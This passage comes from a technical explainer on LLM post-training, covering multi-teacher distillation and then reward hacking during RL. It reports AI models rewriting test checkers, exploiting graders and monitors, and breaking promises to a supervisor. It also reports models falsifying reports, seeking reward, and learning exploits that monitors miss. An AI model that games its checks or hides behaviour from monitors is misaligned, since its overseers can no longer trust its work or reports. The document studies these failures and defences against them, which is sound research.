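| Science | 64.7% | 53.1% | 53.8% | 40.1% | 49.6% |
| Instructions | 67.8% | 53.1% | 49.6% | 59.5% | 50.6% |
| Tool use | 57.6% | 54.3% | 46.1% | 40.8% | 59.1% |

No score fell by more than half a point, and mathematics training helped science more than science training did. Tool use was the only domain that gained almost nothing from training on the others. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that training on chat prompts with a reward model improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics with a verifier. Open-ended tasks, however, improved only with a reward model.

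Forgetting is clearer when a model is trained on domains one after another. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on science before mathematics lowered performance in both, and mixing the two largely avoided the drop.

### Multi-teacher on-policy distillation

Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes improvement in one skill at the expense of others as a "see-saw" effect. Its remedy is multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), which Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, set out in more detail:

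1. Developers fine-tune a base model on examples from every domain.
2. They train one copy per domain with RL, using whatever reward and settings suit that domain. These copies become the specialists, and their weights no longer change.
3. They return to the fine-tuned model, now the student. It writes an answer to a prompt, the specialist for that prompt's domain computes its own probability for each token of the answer, and the trainer moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's.

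Let π be the student and π_d the specialist for domain d. The loss is

L = E[ (1/|y|) Σ_t Σ_v π(v) · log( π(v) / π_d(v) ) ],

where y is an answer sampled from the student and v runs over every possible token at position t. The inner sum is the KL divergence of the student from the specialist. Holding the earlier text fixed, its gradient is

Σ_v ∇π(v) · log( π(v) / π_d(v) ) + Σ_v ∇π(v),

and the second sum is zero because probabilities always add up to one. Lowering the loss is therefore a policy-gradient update in which each sampled token has its own advantage:

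A_t = log π_d(y_t) − log π(y_t).

If the student gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the first token gets an advantage of log(0.9/0.5) = +0.59 and the second gets log(0.1/0.5) = −1.61. Using this method in existing GRPO software requires changing only the advantage calculation. Because the formula holds the earlier text fixed, a token gets no credit for leading to later text on which the two models agree.

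With eight answers of 1,000 tokens each, GRPO gets eight rewards, and it has no training signal if they are all equal. Distillation gets 8,000 advantages from the same answers, one per token. Distillation doesn't need a group, so Ma and colleagues sample one answer per prompt, and the student can learn from problems it never solves. But the 8,000 advantages don't contain a thousand times as much information as the eight rewards, because the student and the specialist agree on most tokens. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics training, the KL divergence began at only about 0.04 per token. The advantages also measure agreement with the specialist, not correctness, so the student can copy the specialist's mistakes. Xiaomi therefore adds a multiple of the ordinary GRPO advantage by default.

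### How much of the specialists' ability survives

Ma and colleagues compared MOPD with four alternatives on Qwen3-30B-A3B. The last column shows the average score over the three domains, scaled in each domain so that the fine-tuned student is at 0 and the specialist is at 1. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software repair tasks.

| Method | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | IFBench | SWE-bench Verified | Gap closed |
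|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before combining | 45.4% | 54.5% | 42.7% | 35.8% | 0 |
| Specialists | 54.8% | 63.7% | 78.4% | 51.2% | 1 |
| One mixed RL run | 52.7% | 63.8% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 0.88 |
| RL on one domain after another | 48.5% | 61.9% | 77.1% | 47.8% | 0.78 |
| Fine-tuning on specialists' answers | 51.6% | 63.4% | 81.0% | 45.8% | 0.82 |
| Merging weights (better of two methods) | 49.4% | 64.0% | 78.2% | 48.8% | 0.86 |
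| MOPD | 51.5% | 65.3% | 77.9% | 50.4% | 0.94 |

In the sequential run, mathematics accuracy declined while the model trained on software, the last domain. MOPD's lead over mixed RL is less certain, because more than half of it comes from eight additional software repairs out of 500, and Ma and colleagues ran that evaluation once.

MOPD levelled off after about 25,000 instruction-following samples and 30,000 software samples, whereas mixed RL needed 150,000 to 180,000 in each domain. The MOPD figures exclude training the specialists, which took another 150,000 to 175,000 samples each. *To Mix or To Merge* includes specialist training in its totals. Its mixed run averaged 61.2% on nine benchmarks and took 10,051 GPU-hours, while specialists plus distillation averaged 61.6% and took 17,230. Merging the specialists' weights with no further training averaged 61.0%.

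The accuracy gain alone is therefore a weak argument for specialists. Ma and colleagues make the more practical argument that separate teams can work in parallel and a failed run sets back only one domain.

### MiMo, DeepSeek and Nemotron

Xiaomi used MOPD for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek entirely replaced its mixed RL stage with distillation from more than ten specialists, which are still trained with GRPO. DeepSeek also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties. NVIDIA kept a mixed RL stage for Nemotron 3 Ultra and followed it with two rounds of MOPD. Between the rounds, it trained new specialists from the improved student.

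The Xiaomi and NVIDIA reports compare the student with its specialists:

| Model and benchmark | Before MOPD | Best teacher | After MOPD | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| MiMo, SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| MiMo, BrowseComp (web research) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 | 32% |
| MiMo, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 | – |
| Nemotron, Terminal Bench 2.0 (command line) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 173% |
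| Nemotron, SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 | 88% |
| Nemotron, GDPval (office work) | 28.9 | 49.5 | 46.7 | 86% |
| Nemotron, BrowseComp | 31.0 | 51.0 | 44.4 | 67% |
| Nemotron, LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 92.4 | 89.0 | 32% |
| Nemotron, HLE | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 | 17% |

Xiaomi's claim that MOPD "preserves peak performance of the strongest teacher across all domains" is inconsistent with its BrowseComp result. In creative writing, the best teacher was the student itself, so the 3.9-point drop there is ordinary forgetting.

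NVIDIA attributes the small gain on HLE to the reasoning specialist having learned from a large set of DeepSeek-V4-Pro solutions that the student had never seen. The student rarely writes that kind of reasoning, and a specialist can score only what the student writes. On other tasks, NVIDIA first fine-tuned the student briefly on data like the specialist's. Without this warm-up, the student reached only 35.3 on GDPval and 33.0 on BrowseComp, closing 31% and 10% of the gaps. Much of the gain on these two benchmarks therefore depends on ordinary supervised training.

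The developers also disagree about how much of the specialist's distribution to use. DeepSeek compares probabilities across the whole vocabulary, because advantages based on one sampled token are noisy and often make training unstable. NVIDIA found that matching the full distribution, or only the most likely tokens, did not improve results and did worse on some agent tasks. When Ma and colleagues used the specialist's 64 most likely tokens, they closed 91% of the gap, slightly less than with a single token. Using more of the distribution may matter less than how closely the specialist resembles the student.

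Newer models are still trained this way. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes distilling twelve specialists into a 250-billion-parameter model. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that scores on some benchmarks peaked within a few steps of distillation and then declined.

### Specialists that drift too far

Training with a stronger teacher can make the student worse. When Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the initial KL divergence was about 0.19 per token instead of 0.04. The student's AIME 2026 score fell from 54.5% to 51.6%, and with the 64-token loss it fell to 0.4%.

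Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, argue that specialists trained from the student's own checkpoint can also drift too far from the student. They prepared several students that differed in how many of their ten most likely tokens matched those of one image-reasoning specialist. Students with more overlap gained more from distillation (correlation 0.89). As two specialists trained separately with RL, each one's overlap with their common starting model fell steadily.

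Gu and colleagues train the specialists together. Each specialist alternates between GRPO on its own domain and distillation from the others, and a simple merge of their weights produces the final model. They report that this model outperformed models trained with mixed RL or MOPD, and even the individual specialists, on text, image and video reasoning.

NVIDIA's warm-up results support the idea that overlap matters. But the correlation comes from one teacher and one benchmark, and Gu and colleagues also prepared the students differently. Ma and colleagues trained their specialists separately to the end, and their student still closed at least 91% of the gap in every domain, so drift doesn't always prevent learning. Training the specialists together also gives up the practical advantage of MOPD, which is that each team can finish or restart its specialist independently.

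### Adding one domain after another

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Denser ≠ Better*, tested whether token-level signals protect a model's older abilities when it is trained on one domain after another. They used self-distillation, in which the teacher is a copy of the model that also reads a solution or feedback hidden from the student. They trained the model on mathematics, science, tool use and programming, in that order.

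Self-distillation with a frozen teacher learned faster than GRPO at first. After the mathematics stage it scored 56.4% on AIME problems, compared with 44.7% for GRPO and 32.7% before training. By the end of the sequence its mathematics score had fallen to 34.4%, and its tool-use score was 9.9%, down from 48.9% before training. A version whose teacher was gradually updated towards the student collapsed in the third stage. GRPO finished above the starting model in every category.

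The paper's theorem offers a reason. Suppose a model solves a problem by either of two methods, each 20% of the time, and fails otherwise. The smallest change, measured by KL divergence, that raises its success rate to 80% is to use each method 40% of the time, which gives a divergence of 0.33. A teacher that has been given a solution by the first method may instead use that method 70% of the time and the second 10%. The success rate is still 80%, but the divergence is 0.59. The extra divergence doesn't improve performance on the task, and earlier research links such divergence to forgetting.

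Self-distillation also learned more in the early stages, so the comparison with GRPO doesn't hold the amount of learning constant. The comparison doesn't test MOPD either, which mixes all domains in every batch and uses teachers that haven't seen a hidden solution. The result is more relevant to developers who want to add a domain to a finished model.

### A stable run that learned nothing

Sometimes RL fails to produce a specialist. Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model on about 280 SWE-bench tasks to repair code by running commands in a sealed container. In the first run, the reward was 1 if the tests passed and 0 otherwise. Entropy fell from 0.42 to 0.03 in about 30 steps, and the outputs shrank to around four tokens.

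Five more runs added Clip-Cov, a KL penalty, partial rewards and a declining learning rate, among other changes. The sixth run remained stable until Verma stopped it at step 146, but its mean reward had fallen from 0.196 at step 16 to 0.181. Only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The partial rewards prevented groups with no training signal, but they rewarded running commands and producing edits whether or not these repaired anything.

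Verma concludes that the model solved too few tasks for RL to reinforce. The runs don't show whether a larger model, more tasks or better partial rewards would have been enough, because none of them varied these separately.

Distillation was the next step because a capable teacher can score every token of a failed repair, so the student can learn before it succeeds. Verma has so far tested the distillation software only on GSM8K, where the student was already close to its teacher and any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. Nemotron's HLE result gives reason for caution about software repair, because distillation helped little when the student seldom wrote the kind of reasoning its teacher had learned. Verma recommends supervised training first if the student can't yet produce well-formed tool calls.

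## Reward exploitation during training

Reward exploitation, also called reward hacking, occurs when a policy earns a high reward without doing what the designers intended. Unlike a verifier's random errors, a flaw that the policy can reliably trigger gives GRPO a consistent behaviour to reinforce.

### How a rare exploit spreads

Suppose a policy fails to solve a programming problem in eight attempts, but in one of them it rewrites the test so that any program passes. The verifier gives that attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0. The cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single correct solution would get, and each of the others gets −0.38.

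The exploit can be rare at first. If it appears in 1% of answers, 7.7% of groups of eight contain at least one answer that uses it. A training step with 512 answers, as in R1-Zero's run, would contain about five such answers.

The effect is weaker when other attempts solve the problem legitimately. If four of the other seven do, five of the eight attempts pass, and each of the five gets an advantage of +0.77. The exploit is then reinforced less than a third as strongly as before, and each legitimate solution is reinforced as strongly as the exploit.

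Hard prompts are the most exposed to reward exploitation, as a simple model illustrates. Suppose every attempt is an honest success, an exploit or a failure, and each update changes the log-odds in proportion to the advantage. Honest successes and exploits earn the same advantage, so the ratio between them stays constant while failures disappear. A policy that starts with 40% honest successes and 1% exploits ends with 2.4% exploits, but one that starts with 0.1% honest successes and 1% exploits ends with 91%. In a real language model, exploits probably gain an even larger share, because the same exploit, such as rewriting a test, works on every problem, while each problem needs its own honest solution.

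*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models learn to exploit their reward during training. The model receives one file with an arithmetic puzzle and another with the program that checks the answer, and it may edit both. It earns its reward if the checker it returns accepts the solution it returns. The researchers also checked each solution against the original puzzle, but did not use that result in training. When they trained eight models directly with GRPO, only two learned to exploit the reward.

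The researchers then fine-tuned the models that had not taken up the exploit on about 15,600 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini, which sometimes cheated when it could not find a solution. They kept every solution that passed, so about 1.2% of the examples contained cheating. GRPO raised the exploit rate of one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model from almost zero to 96%. A Llama model of similar size never took up the exploit, so the starting frequency isn't the only factor. Some models began using exploits when their real success rate levelled off, and others abandoned correct solutions.

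In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found that including easier problems in training can reduce exploitation, as the simple model predicts. At the extreme of difficulty, a task has no honest solution, so only exploits can earn the reward. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), environments that are open to cheating, or impossible to solve without it, contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour.

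### What policies exploit

Some exploits target the parser, the code that extracts what the grader will check. Others target the score for intermediate steps. *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*, a Stanford student report, describes the second kind in a controller that directs frozen language models and was trained with PPO, not GRPO.

| Target | Documented case | Published rate |
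|---|---|---|
| Tests | Khalifa and colleagues: a 7-billion-parameter model rewrote the checker so that it always passed | 96% of outputs |
| Answer parser | Khalifa and colleagues: the grader read the puzzle from the model's own file, and a 3-billion-parameter model changed the target number | 61% of outputs |
| Judge model | Wong and colleagues: a model that overwrote tests added explanations after its code | From 5% to 29% of exploits |
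| Step scores | *Reward Density and Process-Reward Hacking in a Code-Repair MDP*: a controller collected step rewards at the expense of repairs | – |
| Length or format bonus | Wong and colleagues: a model that earned reward for each fact in a biography added false ones | – |
| Tool-use bonus | Verma: a search agent earned reward for matching retrieved text while its accuracy fell | Match of about 88%, accuracy of 19.9% |

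Printed test results with labels also became more common, appearing in 5% of exploits in runs without a monitor and 21% in runs where a judge penalised exploits. Each of these features correlated only very weakly with the judge's mistakes, so no single feature explains why the judge failed.

### A search agent's reward rises while its accuracy falls

Verma's search agent, the 4-billion-parameter model from the entropy experiments, had earlier trained on the sum of its F1 word-overlap score and four secondary terms:

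r = F1 + w₁ · grounding − w₂ · cost − w₃ · redundancy − w₄ · invalid actions.

Grounding measures how well the answer matches the retrieved passages. The other three secondary terms penalise the number of tool calls, near-duplicate searches and malformed calls. Verma added these four terms because two agents can be equally accurate while one searches for evidence and the other guesses from memory.

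| Step | Reward | Accuracy on held-out questions | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising | 26.8% | Grounding improved and searches stayed under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | 19.9% | Grounding reached about 88%, with about one search per question |
| 1,302 | Collapsed | Poor | Outputs ran into the length limit |
| 1,416 | Collapsed again | Poor | Verma had doubled the length limit |

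*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) quotes a formal definition that fits the first two rows. A training reward is hackable if some change to the policy raises the average training reward while lowering the average true reward. Verma says reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but accuracy had already fallen by step 1,000. Doubling the length limit didn't prevent a second collapse, so truncation was probably not the main cause.

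The summed reward includes the grounding bonus whether or not the answer is right. If w₁ is 0.5 and the penalties are zero, a wrong answer scores 0.5 when it is copied from a retrieved passage and 0 when it comes from memory. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so in a group of wrong answers it can enlarge this bonus, like any small added reward, to a full-sized advantage. Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the timeline shows about one search per question. The agent more likely learned to search once and copy, which earns the grounding bonus and avoids the penalties.

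The remedy was to pay the secondary rewards only for correct answers:

r = F1 + g · B, where g = F1 / (1 + e^(−F1)).

B is the sum of the four secondary terms, and g is a gate that equals 0 when F1 is 0, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. The copied wrong answer now scores 0. A correct answer scores 1 from memory and 1.37 with full grounding.

Verma reports that the exploitation then stopped and that the agent's best results came from this reward. With a smooth gate, a partly correct answer still earns some reward for good evidence. One of Verma's arguments for the gate is that it keeps the reward differentiable, which is unnecessary because the policy gradient never differentiates the reward.

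The gate also removes penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that fails after twenty redundant searches loses no reward for them. If every F1 score in a group is zero, the group provides no learning signal. If the agent almost never succeeds, Verma therefore advises starting with supervised training, partial credit or easier questions. The gate gives no protection when the policy can exploit the correctness check itself, as in Countdown-Code.

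Verma's later comparisons support the gate but only part of the explanation for the collapse. A run with the plain sum did not collapse, but it performed worse. A run with F1 alone made excessive tool calls and collapsed, and Verma stopped it at about step 600. A constant gate performed worst of the reward structures tested. Verma's early accuracy figures are noisy, so the size of the fall from 26.8% to 19.9% is uncertain.

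### Stronger checks and monitor penalties

The most direct defence is to close the loophole. Wong and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in a programming environment where the policy could redefine the function that runs the tests. The model ended up solving far more problems when they removed this loophole than when they left it open and penalised exploits with ordinary monitors. However, someone has to find a flaw before it can be fixed, and the policy may then try to exploit another. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes how the Qwen team blocked certain GitHub actions while training a coding agent, which then tried to get around the block with other commands.

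A monitor is a model or program that flags suspected exploits during training, so that the trainer can reduce their reward. Wong and colleagues tested a judge, which was a much larger Qwen model that read the output, and a probe, which was a small classifier that read the policy's internal activity. They set each to flag about 5% of honest answers by mistake and repeated every experiment with ten random seeds. Most of the penalised runs still learned the exploit. Compared with before training, the policy finished slightly better at programming with the judge and slightly worse with the probe.

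The researchers also simulated monitors that made random errors, which a policy can't learn to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors did as well as the real ones or better, even though the real ones were at least as accurate before training.

The environment paid 3.0 for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. Against the 90%-accurate monitor, the average reward was 0.8 for cheating and about 1.25 for an honest attempt when the policy solved 35% of problems. A penalty of 3.0 for each flagged answer reproduces both numbers:

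Cheating: 3.5 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8.

Honest attempt: 0.35 × 3.0 + 0.5 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25.

With the same values, cheating yields more reward on average than honest attempts once the policy solves fewer than 20% of the problems. A monitor that is good enough on ordinary prompts can therefore fail on hard ones.

Wong and colleagues found that better monitors helped. They trained a probe on outputs from three runs that had learned the exploit. The probe prevented exploitation when they repeated those runs and suppressed it in seven new ones, but a developer has to let several runs learn the exploit to collect the training data. Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training, while letting a judge reason before judging did not help consistently. In the researchers' other two environments, on medical advice and biographies, some improved designs kept exploitation at the level seen before training.

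Penalising the exploits that a monitor detects can teach a policy to use exploits that it misses.

### GRAFT

*Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the monitor without changing the reward. Its method, Gradient Routing Adapter Fine Tuning (GRAFT), freezes the original model and adds two adapters (small sets of new parameters) to every layer, one for behaviour to keep and one for behaviour to remove.

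1. The policy writes its rollouts with both adapters switched on.
2. A rollout that the monitor doesn't flag updates both adapters.
3. A flagged rollout updates only the removable adapter, with twice the usual weight.
4. The policy also practises with the removable adapter switched off, ideally in a separate environment that has no loopholes. These rollouts update only the adapter to keep.
5. After training, the developer deletes the removable adapter.

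When GRAFT computes advantages, it leaves flagged exploits out of the group's mean reward but keeps them in the standard deviation. Suppose a group contains a flagged exploit and an honest success, both with a reward of 1, and six failures with a reward of 0. The mean is then 1/7 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the honest success gets an advantage of (1 − 1/7) / 0.433 = +1.98 and each failure gets −0.33. These seven advantages sum to zero, so the exploit doesn't affect the balance of updates to the adapter that the developer keeps. The exploit also gets +1.98, but this strengthens only the part that the developer will delete.

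Ward and colleagues tested GRAFT on Qwen3-8B in Countdown-Code, after the same kind of contaminated fine-tuning. Their monitor caught every case where the model replaced the checker with a trivial one, and nothing else. For example, it missed a checker that no longer required the model to use each number only once. They measured problem-solving on a version of the puzzle with nothing to exploit.

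| Training | Exploit rate | Problem-solving |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 4.7% | Starting level |
| GRPO alone | Most outputs | Far below the starting level; two of three runs collapsed |
| Penalty for flagged exploits | About 26%, by removing the rule on reusing numbers | – |
| Both adapters, without routing | About 22% after deletion | Same as GRAFT |
| GRAFT, before deletion | Up to 38% | – |
| GRAFT, after deletion | Almost zero | About 16 points above the starting level |

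The penalty eliminated every exploit the monitor could detect, so a developer who relied on that monitor would have thought the policy was not exploiting the reward. Results were similar across several penalty sizes. With GRAFT, the undetectable exploits never became common, even before deletion. Ward and colleagues suggest that the policy was already earning its reward through the detectable exploit and so explored others less.

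That explanation doesn't cover every test. In six small environments with a 135-million-parameter model, the policy kept producing undetectable exploits throughout some runs, yet deleting the adapter still removed most of them. The adapter may have learned features common to detectable and undetectable exploits, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for this weak. If the two kinds have little in common, GRAFT can fail to remove the undetectable ones.

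GRAFT often does worse on the intended task than a reward penalty. Useful skills may end up in the adapter that the developer deletes, and if every rollout becomes an exploit, there are no legitimate solutions to reinforce. Some training without the removable adapter can also be essential. Omitting this training reduced performance to nearly zero in two of the small environments but made no significant difference in Countdown-Code.

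The RL results cover single-turn tasks, models of up to 8 billion parameters and rule-based monitors with simple blind spots. Ward and colleagues chose settings where penalties were known to fail, so the comparison doesn't show how often penalties fail in practice. They also tested a 32-billion-parameter model on long coding tasks, but used supervised training and ran each method once.

Two other methods rely less on detecting exploits. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* separates honest updates from cheating ones without labelled exploits. It suppressed about 63% of the cheating, less than methods that use labels. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) adds a term to the training objective and uses no monitor. In a GRPO programming run, the added term cut the exploit rate from 49.8% to almost zero and preserved most of the accuracy gain.

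### What developers disclose

Developers have disclosed incidents and audits, but they rarely report how often models exploit rewards in production training. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of RL on Mythos Preview after seeing signs of exploitation. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also exploited a reward for honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic resumed training from an earlier checkpoint and changed the environments.

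By that spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than it could check them. In April it froze changes to its production environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process and flagged over 10% of the environments. This figure counts environments instead of rollouts and includes broken tasks and configuration errors, so it is not an exploit rate. Human reviewers had also dismissed some valid warnings as false alarms. In a later assessment, Anthropic said that reducing exploitation becomes harder as models advance.

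Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. The company tries to avoid this because monitors rely on that reasoning, and training on it could teach a model to hide it. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* cites Anthropic's figure that about 8% of chains of thought were exposed to the reward function. The same error affected Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

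OpenAI has described a milder case involving a reward model. According to Rogero, the company built the reward model to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona, but it gave higher scores to outputs that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The policy learned to mention them, and the behaviour spread to later models when OpenAI fine-tuned them on some of the policy's outputs.

Both companies have since added monitoring. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks in the summer of 2026 and added a classifier to detect attempts to escape the training environment. It modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade detection.

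## What exploited rewards teach beyond the task

A policy that earns reward by rewriting a test may learn only to rewrite tests, or it may learn a broader habit, such as working out what the grader will accept and producing that in every task. Developers can close a loophole once they know of it, or try to remove the exploit afterwards with a method like GRAFT. The broader habit is harder to detect, because the policy behaves well wherever the grader rewards good behaviour.

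### Reward-seeking and reward exploitation

Reward-seeking means acting on what the model expects the grader to reward rather than on what the task requires. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) define it as the extent to which a model forms beliefs about its grader and acts on them. The grader can be a reward model in training, a scoring program in a test or a monitor in everyday use. A model may seek reward in programming tasks that resemble its training but never in ordinary chat. The definition covers models that value approval for its own sake and models that want it for another purpose, such as avoiding retraining.

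Reward exploitation concerns what the model does, whereas reward-seeking concerns why. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives an example of each combination:

| | Exploits the reward | Does not exploit the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons about the grader | Hard-codes the expected test results after concluding that this will score higher | Considers hard-coding them, expects graders to notice, and solves the problem properly |
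| Does not reason about the grader | Steers a boat in circles in a racing game because this collects points | Solves the problem without thinking about the score |

A model that avoids cheating only because it expects graders to notice looks the same as an honest one until it believes nobody is checking.

### Setting the grader against another authority

When the grader and the user want the same thing, the model's behaviour can't show which of them it is following. Telling the model in the prompt that they disagree is an unreliable way to find out, because the model may disbelieve the prompt or recognise a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward that choice.

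They therefore change the model's beliefs through training. Synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF) trains a model on invented articles, memos and papers that treat a false claim as fact. Most of the claims here concern harmless choices in Python, such as whether to build a list with a one-line comprehension or an explicit loop. The documents describe what an authority prefers but never show a model complying, because the trained model might simply imitate that behaviour.

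A single belief leaves the result ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may infer that users like them too. In an early test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European Union law favoured comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started writing them. The final method, contrastive SDF, gives two authorities opposite preferences:

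1. One copy of the model trains on about 20 million tokens of documents in which the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops.
2. A second copy trains on documents with these preferences swapped.
3. Both copies solve the same programming tasks, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

If the two copies use comprehensions at rates R₁ and R₂, the gap is R₁ − R₂. A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the users. To average over many tasks, Højmark and colleagues use log-odds instead:

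Δ = log( R₁ / (1 − R₁) ) − log( R₂ / (1 − R₂) ).

This keeps effects visible on tasks where the rate is already close to 0% or 100%. Rates of 60% and 40% give Δ = 0.81, and rates of 98% and 95% give Δ = 0.95, so a 3-point difference near 100% counts for more than a 20-point difference around 50%.

The researchers tested the method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They fine-tuned one copy to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measurement correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please.

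They then tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to exploit rewards. Its average gap in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points on comprehensions, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. This is evidence of a wider disposition, because choosing comprehensions over loops has nothing to do with cheating on tests. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the study, adds that a second model, Kimi K2.5, changed far less after similar training. Redwood had also judged that Kimi K2.5 learned to exploit rewards less thoroughly.

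### What changed during o3's training

The main experiment used several checkpoints from a capabilities-only RL run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 programming evaluations, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents left out the grader and set users, leadership and EU law against one another, the gaps stayed flat or changed much less, so a growing willingness to obey any authority doesn't explain the result.

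A second experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but it needs the tool to complete its task. One set of documents says that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other says the reverse. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Gap | Ratio of the odds |
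|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2.1 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about 87% of the time even before it read any documents, so learning that the grader rewarded finishing changed little. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty cut the rate to 9%, even though the same documents said the leadership wanted the task finished. The gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one in a second test, where the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

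Højmark and colleagues matched the two authorities' documents in number, length and tone, but can't rule out that the documents about the grader were more persuasive for some other reason. Such a difference would affect every checkpoint, so it wouldn't by itself produce a rising trend. Later checkpoints might also absorb new documents better, but then the gaps between the other authorities should have grown too.

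The result comes from one training run and doesn't describe the o3 that OpenAI released, which also went through safety training. That later training may remove reward-seeking or merely hide it. In the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a researcher who had examined o3's reasoning calls which of these happens the biggest open question, but considers it clear that later training did not completely remove reward-seeking.

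Reading a model's reasoning is not enough to measure reward-seeking. In evaluations designed to elicit it, two o3 checkpoints reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that about 5% of sampled RL episodes of Claude Opus 4.8 contained internal signs of grader awareness that the model never put into words. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that steering the model's internal activity away from its representation of the grader lowered the training reward, which suggests that the representation helped the model earn reward. However, awareness of a grader doesn't prove that a model would favour the grader over a user.

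Contrastive SDF can also miss related motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could instead produce a model that wants reinforcement for each action, or one that wants to be deployed regardless of its reward. A model that wanted deployment and believed the company's leadership made that decision might follow the leadership in these tests, and so appear loyal to its developers.

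### No such effect in Olmo 3

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) describes an attempt to replicate the study on Olmo 3 during a course called ARENA 9.0. The attempt did not find the increase in reward-seeking. Outsiders can run the same comparison that OpenAI's collaborators ran on o3 because the research institute Ai2 publishes Olmo 3 checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Ai2 also releases the training data, and its paper *Olmo 3* presents the release as a full record of how it made the model.

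Olmo's training is closer than o3's to the methods researchers have published in detail. OpenAI has not disclosed the algorithm behind o3. *Training Olmo 3 to Think and Code* describes a variant of GRPO with active sampling, weight updates during rollouts and DAPO's higher upper clipping bound. Programming rewards came from running test cases. Group-relative training with verifiable rewards therefore doesn't always increase reward-seeking, at least as far as this method can detect.

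The two results can both be right. OpenAI's run was part of building a frontier model, and the trend in o3 emerged over long training. Olmo 3 may have had too little RL to show a similar trend, or its environments may have had fewer flaws that made thinking about the grader worthwhile. A less capable model may also lack a clear concept of a grader separate from the user.

The null result could also come from the measurement. A model must learn the documents' claims and then recall them while it writes code, and Højmark and colleagues found low recall in some environments even with their own models. A model that doesn't recall the claims shows no gap, whether or not it has learned to please the grader. Researchers could test the method by training an Olmo model to please the grader and checking that contrastive SDF detects it, as the original study did with gpt-oss-120b. The replication's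 code, document collections and evaluation outputs are all public, so other researchers can look for such a problem.

Two days after the replication appeared, Meinke wrote that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. The published evidence supports this for some frontier models during training, but Olmo 3 is a counterexample if the claim covers every model trained with RLVR. Meinke also cites an incident in which models hacked into Hugging Face, arguing that training had surely never rewarded this, so the models must have generalised from pursuing high scores. The inference is plausible, but the incident had no control group, and other motives could lead to the same actions.

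### From cheating on tests to sabotage

Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that appears in situations unlike those a model was trained in. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, which examined whether ordinary cheating on programming tasks could cause it.

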